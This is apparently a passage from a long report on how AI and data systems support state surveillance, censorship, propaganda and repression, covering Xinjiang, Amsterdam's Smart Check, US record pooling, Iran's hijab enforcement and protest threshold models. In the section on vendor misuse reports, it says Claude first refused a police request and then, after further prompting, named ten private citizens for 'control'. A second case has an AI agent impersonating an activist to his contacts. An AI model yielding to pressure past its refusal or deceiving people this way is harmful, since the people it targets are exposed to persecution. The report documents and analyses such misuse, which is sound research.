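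The authorities now also use the platform to vet applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes, and to choose politically reliable people for schemes that send Uyghurs to work in distant factories. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that the same contractor built a similar platform in Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia region, for about 281 million yuan (43 million dollars). Human Rights Watch could not establish how police there use it.

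### What social credit is

China does not give every citizen a single national score that rises and falls with their behaviour, although many people outside the country believe it does. In 2014 the central government published a plan for a "social credit system", and the name now covers several separate schemes.

The best known is a blacklist that the Supreme People's Court started in 2013 for people who fail to carry out court judgments, usually by not paying a debt. People on it cannot buy air tickets or seats on the fastest trains. Chinese officials said that by June 2019 the ban had blocked about 27 million air ticket purchases. The courts can also use it against critics. The journalist Liu Hu could not book a flight in 2017 because a judge had rejected his apology in a defamation case as insincere.

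Most of the rest of China's social credit system concerns companies. Each registered company has a code that links its records across agencies, and the tax authority, for example, grades firms on how they pay their taxes. Some cities have tried scoring residents. Rongcheng, on the east coast, started people at 1,000 points, added points for voluntary work and deducted them for traffic offences. In 2019 the national planning agency said cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them. Sesame Credit, a commercial score from an affiliate of the internet company Alibaba, is a separate product that customers choose to use.

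Sania and colleagues cite social credit as an example of an AI system that collects data to score behaviour. That description fits the city pilots better than the national system, which consists mainly of lists and legal records. The Xinjiang platform is much closer to the popular picture of social credit, but it seems to overlap little with the court's blacklist. When Human Rights Watch compared nearly 200 identity numbers from the Aksu spreadsheet with the blacklist, only two matched.

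Officials can also turn systems built to run city services to new purposes. Alibaba's City Brain, which began in Hangzhou in 2016, reads video from traffic cameras and adjusts the traffic lights. Alibaba reported that traffic in one district moved 15 per cent faster. Adjusting the lights doesn't require identifying drivers, but cameras that count cars can also read their plates, and later versions of City Brain connected data from many city departments.

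China's pandemic health codes show how quickly a system built for one purpose can be used for another. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red code according to their risk of infection, and a red code kept people off public transport. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou gave red codes to 1,317 customers of rural banks that had frozen their deposits, some of whom had planned to protest. The public noticed, and the city punished five officials.

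### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Democracies also score people, most often to find fraud. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits, relying partly on a risk model that took nationality into account. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Amsterdam nevertheless tried to build a fair model for checking welfare applications, called Smart Check. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published a detailed investigation of it in 2025.

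The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations to estimate which applications deserved a closer look. It used 15 details, such as an applicant's assets and number of past addresses, and left out nationality, sex and age. The program was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each detail, so a caseworker could see why an application had scored highly.

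In testing, the model still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. Other details can stand in for nationality even when the program is not given it. The developers then gave some past cases more weight in training, which reduced the gap. In a three-month pilot on real applications in 2023, the bias returned in the other direction, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. A correction that works on past cases can fail when new applicants differ from past ones.

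Amsterdam ended the project. According to Sania and colleagues, officials cited evaluation results showing that the model did worse than the existing process. Caseworkers make mistakes too, and supporters of such models can fairly argue that a program's errors are easier to measure.

### Pooling records in the United States

In March 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order that told federal agencies to share unclassified records with one another. Its stated purpose was to stop waste, fraud and abuse by eliminating "information silos". There is a serious case for sharing records. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated in 2024 that fraud costs federal programmes between 233 and 521 billion dollars a year. An agency that cannot check another's records may pay people who have died or who earn too much to qualify.

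Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, soon became a major user of pooled data. It gained access to data on people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for those on low incomes, and asked the tax authority for the addresses of 1.28 million people. The tax authority could match only about 47,000 of them, which shows how hard it is to link records without reliable shared identifiers. A federal judge blocked the tax authority's transfers in November 2025.

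ICE also pays the software company Palantir to combine its data. A 2025 contract worth about $30 million covered ImmigrationOS, which helps the agency choose people to deport and track those who leave. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, which shows possible targets on a map, opens a file on each and scores how likely the listed address is to be current. ICE gets information that government forms don't ask for by buying records from data brokers and access to a tool that searches the locations of very large numbers of phones.

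Supporters say these tools help officers enforce laws that Congress passed, and that better data should mean fewer raids on the wrong house. Palantir says its customers own and control their data and its software logs who looks at what. Opponents answer that people gave their addresses to get medical care or pay taxes, and may stop doing so if the information reaches immigration officers.

Pooling records also creates errors. The government extended SAVE, a service for checking immigration status, so that states could check whole voter rolls against Social Security numbers. In 2025, Texas ran more than 18 million voters through SAVE, which flagged 2,724 of them as "potential noncitizens". Travis County officials found that about a quarter of the people flagged in their county had already shown proof of citizenship.

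These projects and the Xinjiang platform use the same technical steps, from matching records by shared identifiers to listing names and visiting the people listed. They differ in what the government is trying to do, how many people it detains, and whether judges, journalists and state officials can see the errors and object.

### Six systems side by side

Sania and colleagues compared six systems: the Xinjiang platform, Smart Check, Moscow's Sfera, Flock's plate readers, the British face recognition vans and Lavender, an Israeli military program that marks people in Gaza as suspected militants and possible targets. They followed each system through ten stages: idea, public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, launch, oversight, safeguards and current state. At each stage they looked for features that served any of six characteristics of authoritarianism.

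| Characteristic | Where the study found it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive capacity: executive control over force and threats | All except Smart Check | Lavender, with an error margin of 10 per cent, helps choose military targets |
| Accountability erosion: weaker oversight | Lavender, Flock, Sfera, British vans | Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts police and intelligence services |
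| Symbolic safeguards: checks that exist mainly for show | Lavender, Flock | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds confirming that a target was male |
| Information control: including invasive monitoring | Xinjiang platform, Sfera | Police link medical, utility and phone data |
| Anticipatory repression: coercion before any act | Xinjiang platform, Sfera | Moscow police arrest past protesters before holidays |
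| Boundary control: shutting groups out of rights | Xinjiang platform, Lavender, Smart Check | Smart Check's early version wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants |

The Israeli military disputes the account of Lavender and says that analysts check whether each target meets legal criteria.

The study finds at least one enabling feature in every system, in democracies and autocracies alike. It also finds two ways that systems escape oversight. Few institutions can stop a central system such as Sfera, while nobody is clearly responsible for abuse in a scattered network such as Flock's. The study recommends setting performance limits before a pilot begins, because clear results make it easier for officials to cancel a project, as officials in Amsterdam did.

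The type of regime still seems to matter. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) reports that information control and anticipatory repression appear in the Chinese and Russian systems, while symbolic safeguards appear in the American and Israeli ones. A government that has to answer to courts or voters has more reason to appear to have checks in place.

Sania and colleagues state most of the study's limits. They relied on public sources in English about systems that their owners often keep secret. They found little on how most of the systems were designed and tested, and more technical detail on the Xinjiang platform than on Flock's. They also looked only for features that enable authoritarian practice, leaving features that restrain it to later work. As a result, they put Smart Check and the Xinjiang platform in the same row for boundary control,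 although Amsterdam dropped Smart Check after a pilot and officials in Xinjiang used their platform to fill camps.

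## Reading, censoring and imitating citizens' speech

Joined records show where people went, what they paid for and whom they know. To learn what people think, a government has to read what they write, which until recently took human readers. Police can read public posts, and they can get private messages from any company that keeps a readable copy. End-to-end encryption leaves readable text only on the phones of the people talking, so police can't read it unless they seize a phone or join the conversation.

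### From lists of words to judgements of meaning

Keyword filters are fast and cheap, but writers can get around them. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* describes how Chinese internet users called censorship "harmonising" and, when filters blocked that word, *hexie*, wrote "river crab", which sounds almost the same. Others turned their text into a picture and flipped it upside down. Chinese law holds internet companies responsible for what their users post, so the companies hired thousands of moderators to catch what the filters missed.

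A language model follows an instruction instead of a list of banned words, so it can rate a message by how its words fit together. For example, "So glad the mayor spent our money on drains", written after a flood, contains no word worth banning, but a model that also receives news of the flood can classify it as sarcasm. The same instruction works for slang, other languages and, if the model accepts images, upside-down text.

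Models still fail on terms whose meaning they cannot work out, such as a nickname that a group of friends invented last week. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, explains that the harder a state represses speech, the fewer examples of dissent it has for training its programs. Scholars call this broader weakness the "authoritarian data problem". Posts from X or Facebook only partly fill the gap, because people there criticise the government in different words.

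Law concludes that AI cannot censor ideas it has never read. This is most true of programs trained only on posts from inside the country. But developers train general language models on text from much of the open web. Once a moderator spots a new code word, officials can also add it to the model's instructions the same day. Coded speech still delays censorship, but probably for less time than it used to.

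### What it costs to read everything

In a country of 50 million people who each send 40 messages a day, the government would have 2 billion messages a day to read. At 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) per message, that is 60 billion tokens. In 2025 Google charged $0.10 per million tokens for text sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its small language models, so using it to read every message would cost $6,000 a day. If people read the messages instead, at ten seconds each, the government would need nearly 700,000 of them working eight-hour shifts, more than seven times the Stasi's full-time staff.

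The real cost would be higher. Sarcasm is often clear only in context, and a program that reads the ten previous messages with each new one processes eleven times as much text. Stronger models also cost more. The Insider quotes $4.40 for a Chinese model and $25 for an American one, apparently per million tokens of text the model writes. Such text usually costs more than text the model reads, so the costs in the bottom two rows of the table are probably too high.

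| Price per million tokens | Daily cost, each message alone | Daily cost, with ten earlier messages |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $6,000 | $66,000 |
| $4.40 | $264,000 | $2.9 million |
| $25 | $1.5 million | $16.5 million |

China has about 28 times as many people as this imaginary country. At $4.40, reading each message alone would cost China about $2.7 billion a year. Law cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that China spent $198.5 billion in 2019 on "stability maintenance", its term for suppressing unrest. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers pays for chips and electricity instead.

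Dealing with the results is harder. If the program flags 0.1 per cent of messages, officials have 2 million a day to review, which would take more than 4,000 of them at a minute per message. Most of the flags would be wrong because the messages officials want are rare, just as most face recognition alerts in a crowd can be wrong when few of the people in it are wanted. If officials wanted 20,000 of the day's messages and the program caught 18,000 of them, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right.

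A second, stronger model could check the flagged messages. Giving it 3,000 tokens of surrounding conversation for each message would cost $150,000 a day, even at $25 per million tokens. If it kept 90 per cent of the messages the officials wanted and 2 per cent of the others, about 56,000 would remain each day, and the officials would want 29 per cent of those. About 120 officials could look at them all.

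The second model could not recover the 2,000 messages that the first one missed. Two models trained on similar text may also wrongly flag the same joke, so the gain would probably be smaller than calculated here. Neither model can determine whether someone who writes "I could kill the mayor" means it. Officials would still have about 16,000 correctly flagged messages to follow up every day, and officials in Xinjiang could not properly check even a much smaller number of people.

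### Documented cases of machine reading

Companies that sell language models can see what their customers type, so they hold some of the best evidence of how governments use them. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the American maker of the model Claude, describes surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July 2026. In one, a Chinese city's cyber police used Claude to monitor online opinion, search a government database and write daily reports. In a linked case, a police academy student asked for a weekly "stability maintenance" report. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". This could mean intercepting them before they petitioned the government, summoning them for coercive talks or closely monitoring their movements.

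An Iranian unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Assuming 30 tokens a tweet, reading them all would cost about fifty cents at the lowest price in the table. Anthropic also describes a Chinese office that compiles files on religious leaders. The office uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that once took many teams of analysts.

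Mali is the case closest to the imaginary country above. A consultant, probably based in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to write the software for Lakana 360, a platform built for the state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. One component uses a language model to write a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had its warrant requirement removed. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not stop the platform's use because it runs on local models.

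Anthropic can see what these users asked for, but it has to infer who they were from clues such as document templates, locations and users' own remarks. It has high confidence that the Iranian units were associated with paramilitary security bodies, but only medium confidence that another Chinese user, who had Claude score news articles by political sensitivity, was a government contractor. Outsiders can't check the conversations, and because Anthropic chose the most notable cases, they can't show how common such use is. Anthropic also doesn't report whether police acted on the ten names. The suspected contractor's system handled only about 15 to 30 articles a day, few enough for one clerk to read.

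Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that AI has made state surveillance cheaper but has not fundamentally changed whom governments target. Klein also said that some users moved to open-source models after Anthropic's restrictions hindered them.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found similar requests in 2025. Users asked ChatGPT to help design or advertise tools for monitoring social media, including one purportedly for a government client, but typically did not ask it to do the monitoring. The requests show what the users wanted to build, and OpenAI calls its evidence a limited snapshot.

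According to The Insider, Russia's security service, the FSB, hired a company in Kazan to build "Spider", a system that would read Russian and foreign media, pick out activists and forecast protests. The developers could not make it work reliably, and the FSB suspended the project.

### Visa checks and intelligence agencies

Democratic governments use these tools too, and they disclose less than Anthropic does. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* cites reports that in early 2025 the US government began "Catch and Revoke", a program that used AI to review student visa holders' social media accounts, with the stated aim of finding people who appeared to support Hamas. The reports do not establish how the software chooses posts or how often an officer overrules it. In June 2025 the State Department told student visa applicants to make their social media profiles public.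 Officers can read a profile without AI, but a language model would make it practical to read every applicant's full history.

Privacy International, a British campaign group, studied intelligence agencies using leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6 said that their agencies used AI to summarise material, suggest ideas and find key information in large amounts of data. Britain has given another £330 million over four years to a fund that invests in national security technology, though this does not show that agencies use the technology. The group infers that agencies probably also use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. These uses are plausible, but there is much less public evidence for them than for summarising.

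James Ball, a journalist who worked on the Snowden documents, argues in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that a decade ago the NSA was collecting more data than it could analyse, and that AI now removes this obstacle. He recalls that when the agency had to justify its mass collection to Congress, it could point to only one $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. But the agency may have found so little partly because the records contained few terrorists. In that case, better analysis would not have found many more, though it would have made it easier to search the same records for critics.

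### Removing what people write

A platform can delete a message before any official sees it, so censorship avoids much of the backlog that surveillance creates. Mistakes also matter less to the censor, because wrongly deleting a joke does the government almost no harm. A company that faces punishment for what it misses has a strong reason to delete too much.

Some deletions are invisible to the sender. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law reports that a WeChat user then sent a colleague a private joke about Xi and immortality. The message appeared on the user's computer but disappeared from his phone, and the colleague never received it. Another user found that WeChat blocked the same phrase. These accounts suggest that WeChat filters private messages and can react quickly to a new subject. They don't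 show that a language model did the filtering, because adding one phrase to a keyword list would have the same effect.

Leaked files are better evidence that someone has tried to build a censorship system on a language model. A researcher known as NetAskari found them on an unsecured server of the Chinese company Baidu, and the technology news site TechCrunch analysed them in March 2025. According to *Advanced Chinese AI Censorship System Exposed by Dataset Leaked Online* (Apostol, 2025), the files take up about 300 gigabytes and contain 133,000 examples of content for a language model to assess, on subjects such as corruption, labour disputes and rural poverty. The model's instructions tell it to flag political satire, including historical analogies aimed at current leaders, and anything about Taiwan's politics.

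vpnMentor, a website that reviews privacy software, notes that the files' creators are unidentified but that the dataset is marked for "public opinion work", a term associated with state censorship. Xiao Qiang, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, considers the files clear evidence that the Chinese government or its affiliates want to use language models for repression. That inference about intent is reasonable, but the files do not establish that any platform used the system on live posts.

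It is also unclear how many human censors remain. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) estimates that tens of thousands of people monitor online opinion in China. The Insider claims that AI has removed the need for large numbers of moderators, while Law says that programs do the first scan and people still decide unclear cases.

Russia has less computing power to spare. Technical experts told The Insider that the equipment Russia's internet regulator uses could not run the country's traffic through complex AI models in real time. The regulator can still analyse stored traffic more slowly and compile lists of sites to block.

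A government that does not control a platform can try to trick it into removing the government's critics. MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026) describes a Chinese operation that used thousands of fake accounts to report dissidents' accounts.

### Political limits inside the models

A chatbot's developer can control what people learn when they ask it about politics by leaving texts out of the training data, further training the model to refuse some questions or give approved answers, or adding a separate filter that replaces unwanted answers. The filter runs on the company's servers, so it doesn't affect people who download an open-weight model and run it themselves. Limits from training remain in the downloaded model.

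Chinese rules require the output of public chatbots to fit "socialist core values". Tests of R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, show the effect. In January 2025 the American company Promptfoo asked it 1,360 questions on politically sensitive subjects, and it refused about 85 per cent of them. A US House committee later gave the same percentage for the share of answers on such subjects that DeepSeek suppresses or alters. The committee is openly hostile to the Chinese government, but anyone can download R1 and repeat Promptfoo's test. The test used only sensitive questions, so it does not measure how the model answers ordinary ones.

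Skilled users can remove such limits. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a retrained version of R1 that it said would answer the questions the original avoided. But most people never retrain a model, and Chinese models are spreading. The Insider reports that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Z.ai, increased their share of the text processed on the American marketplace OpenRouter from 4 to 21 per cent between January 2025 and June 2026. Most of that text probably has nothing to do with politics.

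Less is known about Russian models. The Insider says the developers of YandexGPT and GigaChat trained them exclusively on state-approved data, but it gives no test results. According to Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance*, new Russian models are supposed to reflect "traditional values" such as patriotism and strong families. A Russian computing expert told journalists that Russia's models lag behind American and Chinese ones, which would limit their influence.

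Western companies also decide what their models will refuse, and governments have begun to take an interest. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. Unlike China's rules, the order doesn't restrict which chatbots the public can use, and Americans can choose between competing chatbots with different limits.

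### Writing in the state's interest

Language models can also produce propaganda. According to Anthropic, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to turn Moldovan news and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. Several outlets then ran the same story, which made it seem independently confirmed. In another case, a user ran about 300 fake social media accounts and wrote testimony on Sudan for two supposedly independent witnesses to deliver at the United Nations. Anthropic links this case with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, but could not confirm that the witnesses delivered the testimony.

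Governments can combine this writing with the monitoring described above. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably Chinese, that were used to produce comments and cartoons attacking American trade policy and to get help designing systems to monitor social media. In another case, ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, but it edited the same person's status reports on other covert operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

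Publishing propaganda is easier than getting people to read it. Anthropic matched text from the Russian accounts to published posts, including a Telegram post with about 2,000 views. The company rated the Emirati operation three on the six-point Breakout Scale and said a higher rating would need evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy.

The strongest evidence that AI can change minds comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four studies with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something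 non-political. The table shows how many points further each kind of partner moved opinions than the control chat did.

| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paid participants | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 12.9 |

The AI models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply on average, against 54 for the debaters, and answered almost at once. When the researchers limited the models' replies to human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. In the fourth study, participants could give part of a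 £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence.

These results don't show that state propaganda works. The participants were volunteers paid for their attention, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, whereas most people would scroll past a stranger's political post in seconds. The conversations were about British policies, and changing someone's view of a policy is probably easier than making them trust a ruler they dislike. When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the shift among the people who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable.

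A state might get around some of these limits if its citizens talked every day to a chatbot it controlled, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations persuade people more than a single one does. Propaganda can also work without persuading anyone, by burying unwelcome news or making critics believe everyone else supports the government.

### AI personas in protest groups

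A program that can converse convincingly could join private conversations to spy on them. Ball imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that build up a posting history over months and then enter the Signal and Telegram groups where people organise protests. Encryption would not keep the personas out, because the groups would have let them in. Ball labels this a near-future hypothetical, and no documented case matches it.

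Two of Anthropic's cases partly resemble a government using AI to imitate citizens. In one, an operator who Anthropic believes was aligned with the Chinese government used Claude to draft messages in Syrian Arabic and translate the replies, to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. The operator spoke no Arabic but still ran the operation, and Claude declined requests to create fake personas on a large scale. In the other, an AI agent copied an Iranian activist's style from about 8,400 of his Telegram posts and held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. The people behind it were linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, not to a state.

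In a third case, the surveillance company S2T was building a system to profile people in Iran and the Gulf. The user had also prepared more than 255 fake accounts. In a leaked brochure from before 2023, the company offered to infiltrate private WhatsApp and Telegram groups with such accounts, but Anthropic found no evidence that this user had reached that stage.

A government could copy an AI persona thousands of times, whereas the Stasi had to recruit each informer. A persona would have difficulty entering small groups whose members know one another. These groups can also ask newcomers to meet in person, which would expose a program but not necessarily an undercover police officer.

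## How being watched changes what people do

A government can use information about its citizens to make them obey in two ways. It can find and punish particular people, or it can lead everyone else to hold back because they expect to be found too. The second is called a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or action because they think someone is watching.

Punishment takes officers, courts and cells, so a government can punish only as many people as its staff can handle. Getting people to hold back out of fear costs the government almost nothing per person, but it depends on what they believe. Suppose joining a march is worth 500 dollars to someone and the fine for joining is 5,000. They will go if they think the chance of a fine is below 10 per cent, and a new camera affects their decision only if it changes that estimate. Officials can raise the estimate by exaggerating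 what their systems can do. Steven Feldstein, who interviewed staff at security agencies around the world, says that agencies often do this, according to Olvera (2024) in *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere*. A secret system can help police punish people, but it deters nobody until they hear of it.

Arrest counts are a poor measure of control, because a low number could mean either that a system is useless or that it works very well. Martin Beraja, an economist at MIT, told Olvera that autocracies "may end up looking less violent" because the technology discourages unrest before it starts.

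### Iran's dress rules

Iran requires women to cover their hair in public. Under a note to Article 638 of the penal code, a woman without "proper hijab" faces jail or a fine, according to NIAC's *SMS Hijab Policing Escalates in Iran*. Morality police used to patrol the streets to enforce the rule. In September 2022, Mahsa Amini, aged 22, died after a patrol detained her, and protests spread across the country. Security forces killed more than 500 people while suppressing the protests. The authorities then pulled back the patrols and looked for penalties they could impose without a confrontation.

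One result was Nazer, a mobile app for reporting unveiled women in vehicles. Stimson Center's *Resisting Iran’s High-Tech War on Women* describes how a report becomes a penalty:

1. A police officer or a civilian enters the car's number plate, the place and the time.
2. The system flags the car online.
3. It sends a warning to the registered owner.
4. The owner faces a fine, and the police can impound the car.

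Iranian authorities vet the civilians who may report women for breaking the hijab law, according to a member of the UN fact-finding mission on Iran in UNOG Newsroom's *Iran Fact Finding Mission*. A person still has to see the woman, but the rest of the process needs little human effort. Accused women also have little evidence to dispute. One who received a warning said that "you don't know who has reported you" and that the police never seem to have proof, according to Alliance of Iranian Women's *Iran intensifies surveillance on women to enforce hijab law*.

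Face recognition seems to have mattered less than officials suggested. Prism's *The Hijab Law and Smart Repression of Iranians* records that Mousa Ghazanfariabadi, who headed the legal commission of Iran's parliament until 2024, called for a move from physical action to facial recognition. But Biometric Update's *Iran marries surveillance infrastructure, national ID to control population* reports that police in the 2025 campaign relied on number plates, ownership records, phone data and the civil registry. One of the main databases, Shahkar, links each SIM card to a national identity number. Sinaiee's *Iran testing advanced surveillance tech to enforce hijab in Isfahan, says watchdog* reports that officials in the city of Isfahan also used devices that imitate a phone mast and collect the codes of nearby phones. Police can use such a code to find a pedestrian's name and phone number, then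 text her without recognising her face.

Filterwatch's *Paradigm Shift in the Repression of Women in Iran* (2025) describes a leaked plan that would go further, linking fixed and mobile cameras to automatic text messages in three stages. In the first, most women would get a general warning. The second would single out women whom officials consider "vulnerable", including divorced women and the daughters of divorced parents, and the third would be for "hostile groups". The government has not announced the plan, and the leak does not show how much of it the police have put into practice.

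Iranian authorities can also suspend a person's SIM card, which blocks access to services such as banking until the owner contacts the security agencies. Some owners had to sign a promise not to post material against state policy. SIM suspensions made up more than a fifth of the threats that the Miaan digital security helpdesk recorded in 2025. These reports come from people who sought help, so they don't show how many Iranians have had a SIM suspended.

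So far these penalties have not brought the headscarf back. In September 2026, AP's *Iran hesitant to enforce mandatory headscarf law as war and economic pressures* described women sitting in Tehran cafes with their hair uncovered, and three women said officers at checkpoints had not commented on their uncovered hair. The government had already put aside a stricter law in late 2024. Politicians close to the supreme leader want a clampdown, but others fear protests during the war with the United States. After many women ran bareheaded in a Tehran marathon on 18 September, prosecutors opened a case against the organisers. The head of the judiciary then told the prosecutor general to pursue "social anomalies" firmly, without specifying penalties, according to the Romanian report *Femeile fără hijab, catalogate drept „anomalii sociale” în Iran*.

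CHRI's *Iran's New Tactics to Crush Mandatory Hijab Resistance* (2025) found that enforcement of the hijab rule had become less visible in Tehran but remained aggressive in smaller cities, where officials threatened businesses that served unveiled women. Fakti.bg's *How the Tehran regime plans to force women to cover their heads* reported that by autumn 2026, supporters of the rule were urging boycotts of businesses run by women who ignore it, and that some women said clinics and banks had turned them away.

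Filterwatch concludes that the state has redesigned enforcement without weakening it. That fits the SIM suspensions and the pressure on businesses, but not what happened on the streets of Tehran a year later. The police could still detect unveiled women and send them messages, but it was harder to carry out the threat against so many of them.

### A hundred people in a square

Large numbers protect people who break a rule together, because the police can catch only some of them. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) builds this idea into a simple model in which each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks for that person.

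Imagine 100 people in a square. One will protest even if nobody else does, so that person's threshold is 0. Another will join once one person is protesting, another once two are, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, which brings in the second, and those two bring in the third, until all 100 are protesting.

Granovetter then replaced the person with threshold 1 by a second person with threshold 2. The first person still starts, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the protest ends with one participant. Removing the person with threshold 1 has the same result. Crowds with almost identical opinions can therefore produce either a mass protest or a single protester.

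In general, let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share protesting at step t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the protest stops growing when F(r) = r. In the first crowd F(0) is 1 per cent and F(1%) is 2 per cent, so the protest grows. In the second crowd F(1%) is still 1 per cent, so it stops there.

The same arithmetic shows why a government would want to make arrests early. The table starts from the original crowd each time.

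| What the police do beforehand | How many people protest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 |
| Arrest the person with threshold 0 | 0 |
| Arrest the person with threshold 1 | 1 |
| Arrest the person with threshold 10 | 10 |
| Arrest the person with threshold 50 | 50 |
| Arrest nobody, but frighten everyone enough to raise each threshold by one | 0 |

Arresting one person at random would still leave about 50 protesters on average. To do better, the police have to know who is likely to act first, and linked records and old protest footage can help them find out. The Moscow police applied this logic when they detained past protesters before holidays. The last row shows the chilling effect, which requires no arrests and no knowledge of individuals, only a little more fear in everyone. Censorship can work in a similar way, since people who never hear of the first ten protesters cannot respond to them.

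A crowd is harder to stop when more people in it have low thresholds. If there are two people at each threshold from 0 to 49, no single arrest prevents the protest, and the police must arrest both people who would start it.

Granovetter's model also suggests that a public square can stay quiet without surveillance. He supposed that crowds of 100 gather at random from a city whose residents have evenly spread thresholds. In 37 per cent of these crowds, nobody would be willing to start. In another 14 per cent, one person would start and nobody would follow. More than half of the gatherings would therefore come to nothing even without police, and a visitor might wrongly credit the cameras. Granovetter also found that when thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, a small change in the spread could raise the final number of participants from about six to nearly 100.

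These results depend on the strong assumptions that people see everyone who has joined, decide one after another, weigh costs and benefits rationally and never go home. Granovetter relaxed the first assumption by letting friends count for twice as much as strangers. A person with a threshold of 50 per cent would then join when only 48 per cent of the crowd was protesting, if 15 of their 20 friends there had already joined. With friendships included, the crowd with evenly spread thresholds usually produced one protester instead of 100.

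When the model is applied to early arrests, its most doubtful assumption is that people's thresholds for joining a protest stay fixed. An arrest can anger people enough to lower their thresholds more than fear raises them, as Mahsa Amini's arrest and death in custody did in Iran in 2022. The model cannot predict whether anger or fear will have the stronger effect.

### Police purchases and unrest in China

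*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to measure the effect of police AI. It matches 9,267 reports of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news articles, with government purchases of face recognition AI in each prefecture, a unit of local government below the province.

They first found that unrest led police to buy more face recognition technology. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much values vary, police contracts for face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes the technology's effect on unrest hard to measure. The places that buy the most AI are often those that already had the most unrest, so a simple comparison could make the technology appear to cause it.

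The researchers therefore used the weather, a cause of unrest that police purchases could not influence. They used an algorithm to pick the combinations of local weather and unrest elsewhere in China that best predicted local unrest. They then tested whether the same conditions led to less unrest in prefectures where the police had already bought more AI.

Unrest rose less under these conditions where police had more AI. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in these conditions went with a rise in unrest of 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation higher, unrest rose by 0.69, a quarter less. A similar increase in the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras reduced the rise to 0.34. Cameras without AI had no such effect, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies. A year after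 buying AI, police forces hired fewer people and gave a larger share of the new jobs to desk staff.

These results support the idea that face recognition adds to the effect of cameras. However, although the weather is close to random, the amount of AI that each police force bought is not, so some unmeasured difference between prefectures could still explain the result. Beraja and colleagues tested several other explanations, including past unrest and police hiring, and none accounted for it. The estimate for AI alone is also imprecise, with a rough 95 per cent range from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half.

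Only about a quarter of the recorded events of unrest were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott. The researchers found a similar pattern in each category, which makes it less likely that censorship of the most sensitive news explains the result. But they counted reported events, not people, so Olvera overstates the finding by writing that fewer people protest. If protesters moved to a neighbouring prefecture with less police AI, the comparison could also make protest look suppressed when it had only moved. The comparison also doesn't separate any effect of police arresting organisers from that of people staying at home. The researchers say they do not claim that China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

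### Arrests in place of public spending

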